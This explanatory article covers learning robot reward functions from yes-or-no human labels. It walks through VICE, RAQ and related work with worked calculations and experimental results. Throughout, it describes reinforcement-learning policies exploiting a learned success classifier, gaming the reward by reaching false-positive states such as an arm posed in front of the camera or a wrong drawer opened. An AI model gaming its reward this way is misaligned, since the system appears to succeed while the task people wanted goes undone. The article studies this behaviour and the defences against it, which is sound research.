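# Learning reward functions from yes-or-no human labels on outcomes

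## What does it mean to learn a reward from yes-or-no labels?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces this number. Learning a reward from yes-or-no labels replaces the hand-written rule with one learned from a person's judgements. The person first supplies a few examples of the finished task, and later answers yes or no when asked whether a situation the program has reached counts as success. A second program, called a classifier, learns from these examples and answers to estimate how likely any given situation is to count as success, and that estimate becomes the reward.

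Most of the work on this approach concerns robot arms. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) trains a real arm to push a mug onto a coaster, which will serve as a running example. The mug starts in a different place on each attempt. The learner's only input is a colour camera image, 84 pixels by 84, so it does not receive the positions of the mug and coaster or the angles of the arm's joints.

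### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is the information available to the learner at a given moment, here the camera image. An *action* is the movement the learner commands, here a displacement of the arm's tip. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running the policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a *trajectory*. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state (or state and action) in the trajectory. The goal is to find a policy whose trajectories have the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

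The simplest reward for the mug is 1 when it sits on the coaster and 0 otherwise. This *sparse* reward makes learning hard because an untrained policy may never reach the coaster by accident. All its attempts score zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete miss. A *shaped* reward rises as the learner gets closer to success, for example by subtracting the distance between mug and coaster. But shaping often ends up rewarding behaviour that merely tends to accompany the goal, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, repeat a textbook example of a badly chosen reward, in which a vacuum cleaner robot that earns reward for picking up dirt can dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again.

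Both of these rewards for the mug take one line of code if the program has the mug's position. In simulation it does, so Singh and colleagues could define success there as a mug within 3 cm of the goal. On a real table, the program has only the 21,168 numbers that make up the image, so an engineer must either build a vision system that locates the mug or add sensors to the scene. Earlier projects that Singh and colleagues list used thermal cameras to follow poured liquid, motion capture to track objects, or accelerometers to measure how far a door had opened. Each new task needs new equipment of this kind. Computing the reward this way also partly defeats the purpose of learning directly from images, because it requires the separate perception system that the policy was supposed to do without.

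A person, however, can easily tell from the picture whether the mug is on the coaster. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a plain-language account of the work, gives other tasks that are easy to show in a picture, such as filling a wine glass to a certain level, folding clothes in a certain way or laying a table. But a person cannot judge every state. The mug experiment ran for about 6,200 steps over 90 minutes, and a cloth-draping task in the same study took 25,000. So the person labels a small number of states, and the classifier has to label the rest.

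### How the learner uses its experience

An *on-policy* reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using only data that the policy's current version has just collected. An *off-policy* algorithm keeps past states, actions and next states in a *replay buffer* and trains on them repeatedly. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of reinforcement learning's need for large amounts of data to on-policy learning, and notes that even fairly simple tasks can need millions of steps. At the pace of the mug experiment, one million steps would take a physical robot about ten days.

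The replay buffer also lets the robot reuse old experience as the learned reward changes. Each entry in a buffer usually includes the reward received at the time. Singh and colleagues instead leave the reward out and compute it from the current classifier whenever the algorithm draws an old entry. A new label from the person therefore changes the rewards for everything the robot has already done, and experience that an earlier classifier misclassified remains useful.

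Their algorithm is soft actor-critic, the off-policy method that Haarnoja and colleagues developed. It trains two neural networks together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. It belongs to a family called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, whose objective adds a second term to the reward:

J(π) = E [ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

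Here E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and H is the entropy of the policy's choice in a state. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. The temperature α sets how much entropy counts, and as α goes to zero the objective becomes the ordinary one. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the entropy term led the policy to explore more widely and learn faster. The term also makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, whereas under the ordinary objective it does not change which policy is best.

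### From a yes or no to a number

A *binary classifier* takes an input and returns a probability p that the input belongs to one of two classes. For the mug, the input is a camera image and p is the estimated probability that the image shows success. The training data are images with labels, y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one image is

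loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

with natural logarithms throughout. Suppose the image does show the mug on the coaster. The loss is then 0.01 if the classifier returns 0.99, 0.69 if it returns 0.5, and 4.61 if it returns 0.01. Being confidently wrong costs far more than being unsure.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a failing state that it scores as a success, such as a mug standing just beside the coaster, and a *false negative* is a success that it scores as a failure. In most uses of classifiers, which error is worse depends on the application, but here false positives are generally worse. A false negative withholds reward from some successful states, but training pushes the learner towards states with high scores, so it may settle permanently on a false positive. This is called *classifier exploitation*, and it is the main reason a naive version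 of the method fails.

To turn the probability into a reward, Fu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues take its logarithm:

r(s) = log p(success | s)

A state with p = 0.01 gets a reward of −4.61, one with p = 0.5 gets −0.69, and one with p = 0.99 gets −0.01. The reward is never positive, and the learner can at best approach zero.

One practical reason to use log p rather than p as the reward is that the logarithm puts most of the incentive where p is low, which is where a learner that has never succeeded needs guidance. When p rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the logarithm rises by 2.30 and p by only 0.09. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the logarithm rises by 0.68 and p by 0.49. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often increase smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so the classifier supplies a shaped reward that nobody had to design. They also warn that a neural network can jump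 abruptly from "failure" to "success", and a classifier that does this is hardly better than a sparse reward.

The other reason is theoretical. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward along a trajectory is the logarithm of the probability that success holds at every step. Fu and colleagues build their method on this interpretation, in which a reward is the log-probability of an event and the learner tries to make the event happen. In the mug example, ten steps at p = 0.01 give a total reward of −46.1, while five steps at 0.01 followed by five at 0.99 give −23.1. The learner therefore gets more reward by moving the mug to the coaster early and leaving it there, although nobody wrote a term for speed. If the mug only needs to reach the coaster at some point, success at every step is not quite the right objective, and Fu and colleagues derive a different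 one for an event that should happen at least once.

### What the person supplies

The person provides success examples and answers outcome queries. *Success examples* are states in which the task is already done. In the mug experiment, they were 80 photographs, with no record of how the mug had got there. In an *outcome query*, the system shows the person an image from the robot's own experience during training, and the person says whether it counts as success. There were 25 queries, one every 250 steps, so the *label budget*, meaning examples plus answered queries, was 105. The person did not have to stage any failures, because the states the robot passes through while learning can serve as failure examples.

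Success examples define a condition that many different images can satisfy. For example, a mug's handle may point in any direction, and the robot's arm may rest anywhere in view. A single goal photograph fixes these details, so a learner trained to reproduce it might treat them as part of the task.

Learners have also been trained on many other kinds of human feedback, several of which are easy to confuse with outcome labels. A *demonstration* is a full record of states and actions, such as a person steering the arm through the whole push, and *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from such records. Fu and colleagues point out that, unlike a demonstration, an example of the outcome shows what the result should be but not how to do the task. In a *pairwise comparison*, the person sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, so they may prefer one failed push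 to another. A *numerical score* grades a single attempt on a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats scores and yes-or-no labels as ratings that differ only in the set of permitted values. *Praise or blame for single actions* concerns what the robot has just done rather than the state it has reached. A trainer might well say "good" as the arm moves towards the mug, even though the correct answer to an outcome query at that moment is "no".

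Kaufmann and colleagues classify outcome labels as critique, meaning explicit judgements of a single piece of behaviour that the person only watches. They see a drawback in this kind of feedback, which is that the person must keep a consistent standard from one label to the next with nothing to compare against. That seems easy for a mug on a coaster and harder for a cloth that must lie "smoothly" over a box. Success examples fit less well under critique, since the person is describing a goal rather than evaluating something the robot did. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several types of feedback, suggests treating a specified goal state as descriptive feedback. The method thus combines a description given in advance with evaluations given along the way.

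### Where the idea of asking came from

Programs that learn from human approval predate this work. In 2001 Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent that used people's reactions in an online chat world as its reward. Other researchers trained robotic and simulated dogs with a version of clicker training. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed a more general framework, *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement").

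In TAMER, a person watches the learner and presses a button or speaks to approve or disapprove. The program fits a model of this feedback as a function of state and action, then in each new state takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future reward, but TAMER does not add up future approval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before approving it. The trainer's signal is therefore in effect a direct label on behaviour. An outcome label such as "No, the mug is not on the coaster" doesn't show which of the preceding movements was at fault, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to work that out.

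TAMER's trainer also decides when to give feedback. Several groups developed systems that choose what to ask about. Lopes and colleagues had a learner request demonstrations in 2009, and in 2013 a framework called Advise requested good-or-bad labels on actions, at a rate fixed beforehand. The closest precursor to the outcome query is *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), which starts from the premise that an expert who can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate a skill can often still rate an attempt at it.

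They tested this on a five-fingered robot hand learning to grasp a small, heavy box. After each batch of 15 attempts, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicted a reward for every attempt and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. A selection rule then picked the attempt most likely to improve on the best one so far. The robot repeated that grasp for a person to score between −1000 and 1000 only if the uncertainty was large compared with the noise in the person's ratings. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials of about 150 attempts each, with 6, 12 and 27 queries to the person. The trial with 27 queries needed more because a thumb joint broke partway through. The hand then began to produce grasps unlike any in the model's data, and the number of queries jumped while the robot learned a new way to hold the box.

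Daniel and colleagues chose numerical scores over rankings because, they argued, a ranking of two attempts conveys only one bit of information. Psychological experiments suggest that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies along one dimension. The same objection applies to yes-or-no labels, which also carry at most one bit each. Singh and colleagues reply that binary answers are easier to give and work easily with deep networks that learn from images. The first claim is plausible, but they don't support it with a user study.

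The second claim points to a limit of the 2014 system. Its reward model used a few quantities that the researchers had chosen in advance, the forces at the fingertips, rather than raw sensor data. For the mug, the obvious quantity would be its distance from the coaster, which the camera does not measure. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) improved the rule for choosing queries and tested it on a real pendulum, again with a Gaussian process as the reward model. In 2018, Fu and colleagues removed the need to choose quantities in advance by training a neural network classifier on images of success. Their method did not query the person once training had begun, and the 2019 system reintroduced those queries.

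## Why does a fixed success classifier fail as a reward, and how can the learner's own states repair it?

The simplest way to use a success classifier is to train it on states labeled as successes or failures, then run reinforcement learning with log p(success | s) as the reward. The classifier stays fixed while the robot learns. Singh and colleagues call this the naive classifier and use it as a baseline. Its weakness is that the robot eventually reaches states very different from those in the dataset, where the classifier's output can be almost anything.

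### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

Singh shows this on video. A robot arm has to push a green object onto a red marker, and a fixed classifier supplies the reward. The success probability reaches 1.0, but the robot has not done the task. Instead, it has found an unusual arm movement that appeared in none of the negative examples. A real success could not score higher, so the reward gives the learner no incentive to keep looking for one.

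A policy can exploit even a very accurate classifier. Suppose the robot can reach 20,000 distinct failing states and the classifier wrongly scores 0.1% of them, or 20 states, as successes. A policy that wandered evenly over all 20,000 would reach one of these false positives about once in a thousand steps, so the errors would hardly matter. But reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards states with higher reward. If the reward is log p, 20 steps in an ordinary failing state with p = 0.01 give a total of −92.1, while 20 steps in a false positive with p = 0.99 give −0.2. The policy needs only one false positive that it can reach reliably. If it ends up spending nine-tenths of its time there, the same classifier is now wrong on at least nine-tenths of the states it scores, because its 99.9% accuracy was for a different mix of states.

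More negative examples help only if they cover the right states. Singh and colleagues argue that how much the robot exploits the classifier depends strongly on how the user provides the negatives, and that only a set covering the entire state space rules out exploitation. For the mug and coaster, the negatives would have to include the arm in front of the lens, the mug on its side, the mug off the table and the gripper resting on an empty coaster. The user would have to think of these states, and any others the robot might exploit, before the robot found them.

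Much larger reward models have the same weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer, a general model that estimates the probability of success from a task instruction and eight video frames. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%. The researchers then trained the policy in simulation with the frozen model as its reward, and measured the results from the simulator's own record, which Robometer never received. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's true completion signal, success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2%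 for the policy trained with Robometer and 10.0% for the one trained on the true signal.

The usual accuracy check would not have revealed a problem with the model. It measures the chance that a randomly drawn success scores above a randomly drawn failure, which was 0.85 for Robometer on the starting policy's attempts. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.54, barely better than chance. The average hid this weakness because wrong-drawer failures made up only about a sixth of all failures, and the rest were easier to tell from successes. Against those easier failures, in most of which the robot made little or no progress, the figure works out at about 0.91.

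Luo and colleagues also explain why success and failure can rise together. Training of this kind often penalises the policy for moving far from where it started. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by the exponential of its reward, measured in units that depend on the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If successes and wrong-drawer failures both score one unit above the other failures, each becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to those other failures. Starting from the percentages above, successes rise from 17.2% to 30.4%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14.1% to 24.9%, and the other failures fall from 68.7% to 44.7%. A false positive can therefore spread without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the behaviour it replaces.

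Applying that rule requires only attempts by the untrained policy, so the researchers could test it by predicting the effect of training. On a second task, stacking a particular cube on a block, they predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would go wrong. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked, and did not raise it in the other two. Another model shares this weakness. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model used in these experiments, had already reported that a competing model, RoboReward, often gave its maximum score of 5 when the robot was handling the wrong object.

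Engineers still use fixed classifiers as rewards, sometimes successfully. In *PAKT* (2026), each of four assembly tasks has its own classifier, and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. But using a fixed classifier does not by itself prevent the learner from exploiting the classifier's errors.

### Counting the learner's own states as failures

In 2018, Fu and colleagues proposed repairing the reward by retraining the classifier as the policy learns, with the policy's own states as negative examples. In their method, *variational inverse control with events* (VICE), the user supplies only examples of success. If the policy finds a false positive, it starts to visit that state often. The next round of classifier training labels those visits as failures, which lowers the state's score, so the policy has to look elsewhere. Nobody needs to predict the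 classifier's errors, because the policy produces the missing negative examples by exploiting those errors.

A small calculation shows how strong the correction is. Say that 1% of the success photographs in the mug task show the arm hiding most of the coaster. To the camera, a failing state in which the arm covers an empty coaster looks just the same. In each round the classifier trains on equal numbers of success photographs and states from the policy. The best it can do for a given kind of image is to return the fraction of such images that came from the success photographs:

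D = q / (q + ρ)

Here q is the share of success photographs that look this way, and ρ is the share of the policy's states that do. The table gives D for the ambiguous view (q = 1%) and for a clear view of the mug on the coaster (q = 90%).

| Share of the policy's states that look this way | D for the ambiguous view (q = 1%) | D for the clear view (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
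| 20% | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.53 |

When the policy rarely hides the coaster, the ambiguous view in which it is hidden scores 0.91. Once the policy hides it a fifth of the time, the score falls to 0.05 and the log reward falls from −0.10 to −3.04. The clear view's score also falls, but far more slowly, and is still 0.53 when the policy spends four-fifths of its time there. A state keeps a good score only if it is about as common among the success examples as among the policy's own states. A fixed classifier would keep scoring the ambiguous view at 0.91 however often the policy went there.

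VICE closely resembles a *generative adversarial network*, in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The policy corresponds to the generator, and the success examples correspond to the real images. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, a later method in the same line, write that one can derive the policy's own distribution of states as the correct source of negatives. The procedure they describe adds each round's states to the negatives from earlier rounds, which seems sensible. If the classifier trained only on the newest states, it could forget an exploit that the policy had abandoned, and the policy could then return to it.

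The table also shows that if the policy ever matched the success examples perfectly, D would be 0.5 everywhere and the reward would no longer guide the policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) raise this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They discuss an earlier imitation method whose discriminator ends up at 0.5 everywhere, and conclude that such a discriminator cannot serve as a reward. VICE adopts their solution of building the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator. What the discriminator then has to learn depends on what the reward is supposed to mean.

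### A reward as the log-probability of an event

In VICE the user's goal is an *event*, such as the mug being on the coaster. Let e = 1 if the event happens at a given step and e = 0 otherwise, and let p(e = 1 | s, a) be the probability that it happens when the learner takes action a in state s. Fu and colleagues ask which actions the learner probably took, given that the event happened. The answer is a policy, and it depends on what "happened" means. They work out three versions, called ALL, AT and ANY.

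Each version has its own *backup*, a rule for computing an action's value from the values one step later. Let Q(s, a) be the log-probability that the learner will meet the condition from this step onwards if it takes action a in state s. Let V(s) be the same quantity before the learner picks an action. Let s′ be the next state, and E the average over possible next states.

Under ALL, the event has to happen at every step:

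Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ]

Under AT, it has to happen at one particular step t*, and the other steps don't count:

Q(s, a) = log E[ exp V(s′) ] before step t*

Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) at step t*

Under ANY, it has to happen at least once:

Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) · E[ exp V(s′) ] )

The exponentials turn log-probabilities back into probabilities so the rule can average them. ALL multiplies the chance of the event now by the chance that it happens at every later step. ANY adds the chance of the event now to the chance that it doesn't happen now but happens later.

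ALL can disagree with ANY and AT even in a two-step attempt. In plan A, the robot keeps the mug on the rim of the coaster, where the event has probability 0.3 at both steps. In plan B, the robot moves its arm behind the mug at the first step, when the event has probability 0.01, and pushes the mug to the middle at the second, when the event has probability 0.9. The example assumes that the movements always go as intended. The ANY backup starts from the last step. For plan B, the value there is log 0.9, so the value at the first step is log(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9) = log 0.901 = −0.10. Plan A gets log(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = log 0.51 = −0.67, so plan B scores higher under ANY. Under ALL, plan A scores higher, with log 0.09 = −2.41 against log 0.009 = −4.71 for plan B. AT, with t* as the second step, gives plan A log 0.3 and plan B log 0.9, so plan B scores higher, as it does under ANY.

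Of the three, ANY is the closest to what people usually mean when they ask a robot to do something. Fu and colleagues compared it with ALL on two simulated tasks, moving a running robot to a target position and throwing a block at a target. They wrote the event probabilities by hand so that the results would not depend on the classifier. The two objectives gave about the same average distance from the target over an attempt, but ANY brought the robot or the block closer at its nearest point. This is expected, since ALL, unlike ANY, penalizes the learner for every step spent away from the target.

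The choice of version also determines what the person must supply. Under ALL, every step an expert takes counts as an instance of the event, so learning the event probabilities requires full demonstrations, and the method reduces to inverse reinforcement learning. Under AT or ANY, the event may happen only once, so examples of that moment are enough.

The method is called "variational" because of how it corrects for luck. The question "given that the event happened, what did the learner do?" allows for lucky outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state where the event has probability 0.99 or to one where it has probability 0.01. The backups above value the action at log 0.5 = −0.69. This is the correct log-probability, but a policy built on it behaves partly as if it could choose which state follows. Fu and colleagues therefore hold the environment's dynamics fixed and adjust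 only the policy, so that its trajectories come as close as possible to those in which the event happened. The action is then worth the average of the two log-probabilities, −2.31, which makes the learner more cautious. For ALL, the result is exactly the maximum-entropy objective of soft actor-critic, with log p(e = 1 | s, a) as the reward.

### The discriminator and the training loop

So far the event probabilities have been given, but in practice the learner has to estimate them from the success examples. Fu and colleagues train a discriminator D to separate those examples from the policy's own states and actions, and they restrict it to one form:

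D(s, a) = p(e = 1 | s, a) / ( p(e = 1 | s, a) + π(a | s) )

The policy's probability π(a | s) is already known, so training D with the cross-entropy loss can change only p, the quantity we want to learn.

1. The user supplies success examples, each with a state and an action.
2. The current policy acts and collects a batch of states and actions.
3. The discriminator trains to tell the user's examples from this batch.
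4. The algorithm sets the reward to log D − log(1 − D).
5. The policy updates under the ALL, AT or ANY objective, and the loop returns to step 2.

The reward in step 4 caused some trouble when the paper went out for review. One of the referees who assessed the work of Fu and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference called it a big gap between theory and practice, because the theorems use the log-probability of the event alone and the algorithm subtracts a second logarithm. The same referee asked whether the discriminator depended on the policy, and raised the score after reading the reply. With the form above, a line of algebra removes most of the gap. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p / π, so

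log D − log(1 − D) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) − log π(a | s)

The first term on the right is the reward in the theorems. The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is the policy's entropy, which the maximum-entropy objective already includes. The objection would still apply to an ordinary classifier that leaves out π.

The restricted discriminator keeps the brake from the earlier table. Let q(s, a) be the density of the user's examples and ρ(s) the density of the states that the policy visits. The best discriminator for telling the two apart is q(s, a) / (q(s, a) + ρ(s) π(a | s)). Setting this equal to the form above and solving for p gives

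p(e = 1 | s, a) = q(s, a) / ρ(s)

If the policy doubles the time it spends in a state, the learned p for that state halves and log p falls by 0.69. The formula also shows that p doesn't behave like an ordinary probability during training. It can exceed one, and it changes whenever the policy does, even though the mug's position relative to the coaster in that state is the same. Fu and colleagues claim that p settles on the true probability of the event once the policy and the discriminator have converged. This claim depends on an assumption about where the success examples come from, and in an appendix they acknowledge that the link between the discriminator and the event probability is only approximate.

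The 2018 version was hard to use on a real robot for two reasons. It needs an action with each example of success, but a person who photographs the finished task has no action to supply. It also learns on-policy, which takes millions of steps according to Singh and colleagues. Their version draws the negatives from the replay buffer, fills in the missing actions from the current policy and adds outcome queries.

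### What the 2018 experiments found

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, the learner steers a small agent through a maze to a target position. In Ant, a four-legged robot walks to a target, and in Pusher, a robot arm pushes an object to one. The learner received 1,000 success states for Maze, 500 for Ant and 10,000 for Pusher. They compared VICE with the naive recipe, in which an offline classifier stayed fixed during learning, and with the true binary signal, which correctly indicated at each step whether the event had happened. They measured the final distance to the goal, averaged over five trials, so lower is better.

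| Task | Objective | Offline classifier | VICE | True binary signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | |

VICE finished closer to the goal than the offline classifier in all six comparisons, but some of these results are more convincing than others. On Pusher, the drop from 0.25 to 0.09 is solid even with five trials, because the spread around each mean was only about 0.01. The gap on Ant is also large relative to the spread. On Maze, the difference of 0.15 between the offline classifier and VICE under ALL could easily be chance, since their spreads were 0.29 and 0.19. Choosing ALL or ANY made very little difference to VICE, so most of the gain seems to come from retraining on the policy's own states,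 and the exact objective seems to matter much less.

VICE also beat the true binary signal on Ant and Pusher, which is surprising because a signal that is always correct leaves nothing to exploit. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to shaping. The true signal is a sparse reward, while the learned probability rises as the robot approaches states like the examples, which guides the learner. The Ant results fit this explanation. With the true signal, the average distance was 1.61 and the spread was 1.35, as would happen if some trials had reached the target by chance and others never had.

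Fu, Luo and Levine provide some theoretical support for the shaping. They show that when a discriminator of this form learns from full demonstrations, the function inside it converges to the *advantage* of the best policy, meaning how much better an action is than that policy's average from the same state. An advantage grades every action, including those taken long before the goal is in reach. Their result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because VICE sees only end states rather than full demonstrations. The result also implies that the reward may depend on the physics of the training environment and mislead a learner if the physics changes.

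On Maze the order was reversed, with a final distance of 0.11 for the true signal and 0.20 for VICE. The true signal's trials had a spread of only 0.01, so the learner evidently found the target every time without any guidance. Shaping was therefore unnecessary, and VICE's estimated reward could still be wrong. Mazes may also be especially bad for learned shaping. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an account of MURAL, describes a two-dimensional maze in which the agent must zigzag to the far corner. A classifier smoothed to give gradual rewards gives high scores to states just across the wall from the goal, because they are close to it in a straight line, and the agent gets stuck behind the final wall. The 2018 experiments used a different maze, but a milder form of the same error would explain VICE's wider spread and larger final distance.

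These experiments show that the same success examples are much more effective when the negatives come from the policy. They are weaker evidence that the method is practical, because they used 500 to 10,000 success states, which are easy to generate in a simulator but tedious to photograph by hand.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses this idea. A person watches a real robot learn and confirms each success. The classifier keeps training on these confirmations and treats every unconfirmed frame as a provisional failure, even if it had just classified that frame as a success. A confident false positive therefore cannot become a positive training label and reinforce itself. To guard against sudden errors, the system also gives a reward only after several consecutive frames score above a high threshold, and it adopts an updated classifier only if that classifier scores well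 enough on held-out data. It does not recompute the rewards already in the replay buffer, whereas Singh and colleagues do.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on six tasks with two kinds of arm and changed the lighting partway through. After each change, the updated classifier recovered its agreement with the person's confirmations, while a classifier trained only once still agreed poorly. They describe this as agreement with the confirmations, not accuracy on the task. If the person confirms late or misses a success, the frame goes into the training set as a failure. VICE has a similar problem because it labels everything the policy does as failure, including successful attempts.

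## How do yes-or-no queries enter training, and what did the robot experiments find?

VICE gets its negative examples without human labelling, but the person must supply all the positive examples before training starts. If there are only a few dozen of them, a neural network can memorise those images and score everything else as failure, including real successes. Singh and colleagues wanted to start from about 80 photographs, far fewer than the 2018 experiments used, and make up the difference by asking the person about states the robot reached during training. They presented three methods at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in June 2019. RAQ adds queries to an ordinary success classifier, off-policy VICE learns from the policy's own states without queries, and VICE-RAQ combines the two.

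### The RAQ loop

RAQ stands for *reinforcement learning with active queries*. One training run goes as follows.

1. The person supplies a small set of labelled images, and the classifier trains on them.
2. The robot acts for a while. Each state, action and next state goes into the replay buffer, without a reward.
3. Soft actor-critic draws entries from the buffer, computes the reward log p(success | s) with the current classifier, and updates the policy and the critic.
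4. After a fixed number of steps, the system looks through the states the robot has visited since the last query and shows the person the one with the highest predicted probability of success.
5. The person answers yes or no. The image joins the labelled set with that answer, and the classifier trains again on the whole set.
6. The loop returns to step 2 until the run ends or the queries run out.

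The researchers chose the interval in step 4 based on how long they expected the run to last and how many questions they were willing to answer. For the mug, the interval was 250 steps, or about three and a half minutes.

Each "no" can correct a false positive. Suppose the robot has found that holding its arm in front of the camera scores 0.98. The next query will probably show an image of the arm, the person will say no, and the retrained classifier will score such images lower. Because the algorithm recomputes rewards whenever it draws from the buffer, the arm's earlier visits to that spot will also get lower rewards. But the robot can exploit the error for up to 250 steps before the next query, and it may find another error after this one is corrected. RAQ's classifier also never trains on most of the robot's experience, since 25 labels cover only 0.4% of the states in the mug run.

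### Which state should the person label?

Active learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which examples to label. One of its simplest rules is to ask about the example the classifier is least sure of. For a binary classifier, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of its answer:

H(p) = −[ p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ]

The entropy is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the mug task, the rule would tend to pick borderline images, such as a mug halfway onto the coaster.

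Singh and colleagues write that this rule did not work very well in practice. RAQ instead selects the state at step k, where

k = arg max log p(success | sₜ), over all steps t since the last query

Their main reason is that the classifier has to avoid false positives rather than be accurate everywhere, and only a high-scoring state can be a false positive. For example, the arm in front of the camera has p = 0.98 and an entropy of 0.10, the same entropy as an obvious failure at p = 0.02. The entropy rule would therefore put both near the bottom of the list, but RAQ's rule would put the arm at the top. The other reason is that failures are plentiful and successes are scarce. Asking about the most promising state has the best chance of finding a new success, while asking about a borderline state will often find another failure.

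This reasoning is persuasive, but Singh and colleagues give no figures for the entropy rule, so we can't tell how much worse it was. Their introduction also says that the method selects queries using the classifier's "uncertainty estimates", but the algorithm ranks states by predicted success and never computes an uncertainty. The distinction may not matter early in training. As long as every state scores below 0.5, the highest-scoring state is also the most uncertain one, so both rules pick the same image. They can pick different images only when a state scores above 0.5, which is also when a confident false positive becomes possible.

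The rule can miss false negatives, because if the classifier gives a real success a low score, the person won't see it unless everything else in that interval scores even lower. The fixed timing can also waste questions, since RAQ queries the person every 250 steps even if its best candidate scores 0.02. The system Daniel and colleagues used to train a robot hand in 2014 requested a score only when its model was sufficiently uncertain.

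*AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019), a later system from the same laboratory, changed when the robot asks for labels. It trained a robot to operate a coffee machine and to take a cup out of a drawer, dividing each task into stages with their own success classifiers. The robot asks the person whether an attempt succeeded only when the final state scores above a threshold. If the person says yes, the image joins the success examples and the robot moves on to the next stage. If not, the robot tries to return to the start of the stage and practises again. The person therefore answers no questions while the robot is clearly failing. The number of questions is no longer fixed in advance, but Smith and colleagues report needing fewer than 150 key presses.

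Uncertainty can still be useful when the reward has to work beyond a single training run. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generate imaginary trajectories from a learned model of the environment and ask a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. In every round they generate one trajectory with the highest predicted reward they can find, to expose false positives, as RAQ does. They also generate one on which several reward models disagree, one with very low predicted reward, and one unlike anything the user has already labelled. They want a reward model that still works when the learner later starts from unfamiliar situations, so it has to be accurate over a wide range of states, whereas RAQ's classifier only has to guide one policy through one run.

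### Taking VICE off-policy

To combine RAQ with VICE on a real robot, Singh and colleagues first had to make VICE work with a replay buffer and with photographs that aren't paired with actions.

The first change is that the negative examples come from a replay buffer, which mixes states from every policy since the run began, whereas the 2018 version used only states from the current policy. In principle the algorithm should correct for this with *importance weights*. If a kind of state makes up 10% of the buffer but only 1% of what the current policy visits, each example of it should get a weight of one-tenth. Singh and colleagues leave the weights out, citing earlier work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes VICE, which found that the weights could be dropped both in theory and in practice.

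Leaving them out makes the classifier slower to correct an error, so the robot can collect reward from it for longer. In the earlier example, 1% of the success photographs show the arm hiding most of the coaster. Suppose the policy never hides the coaster in its first 5,000 steps, then hides it in 80% of the next 250. If the negatives came only from those 250 steps, the best classifier would lower the score of this view to 0.01. But the view accounts for only 200 of the 5,250 states in the buffer, or 3.8%, so its score falls only to 0.21. If the policy kept this up for 1,000 steps instead of 250, the score would reach 0.07.

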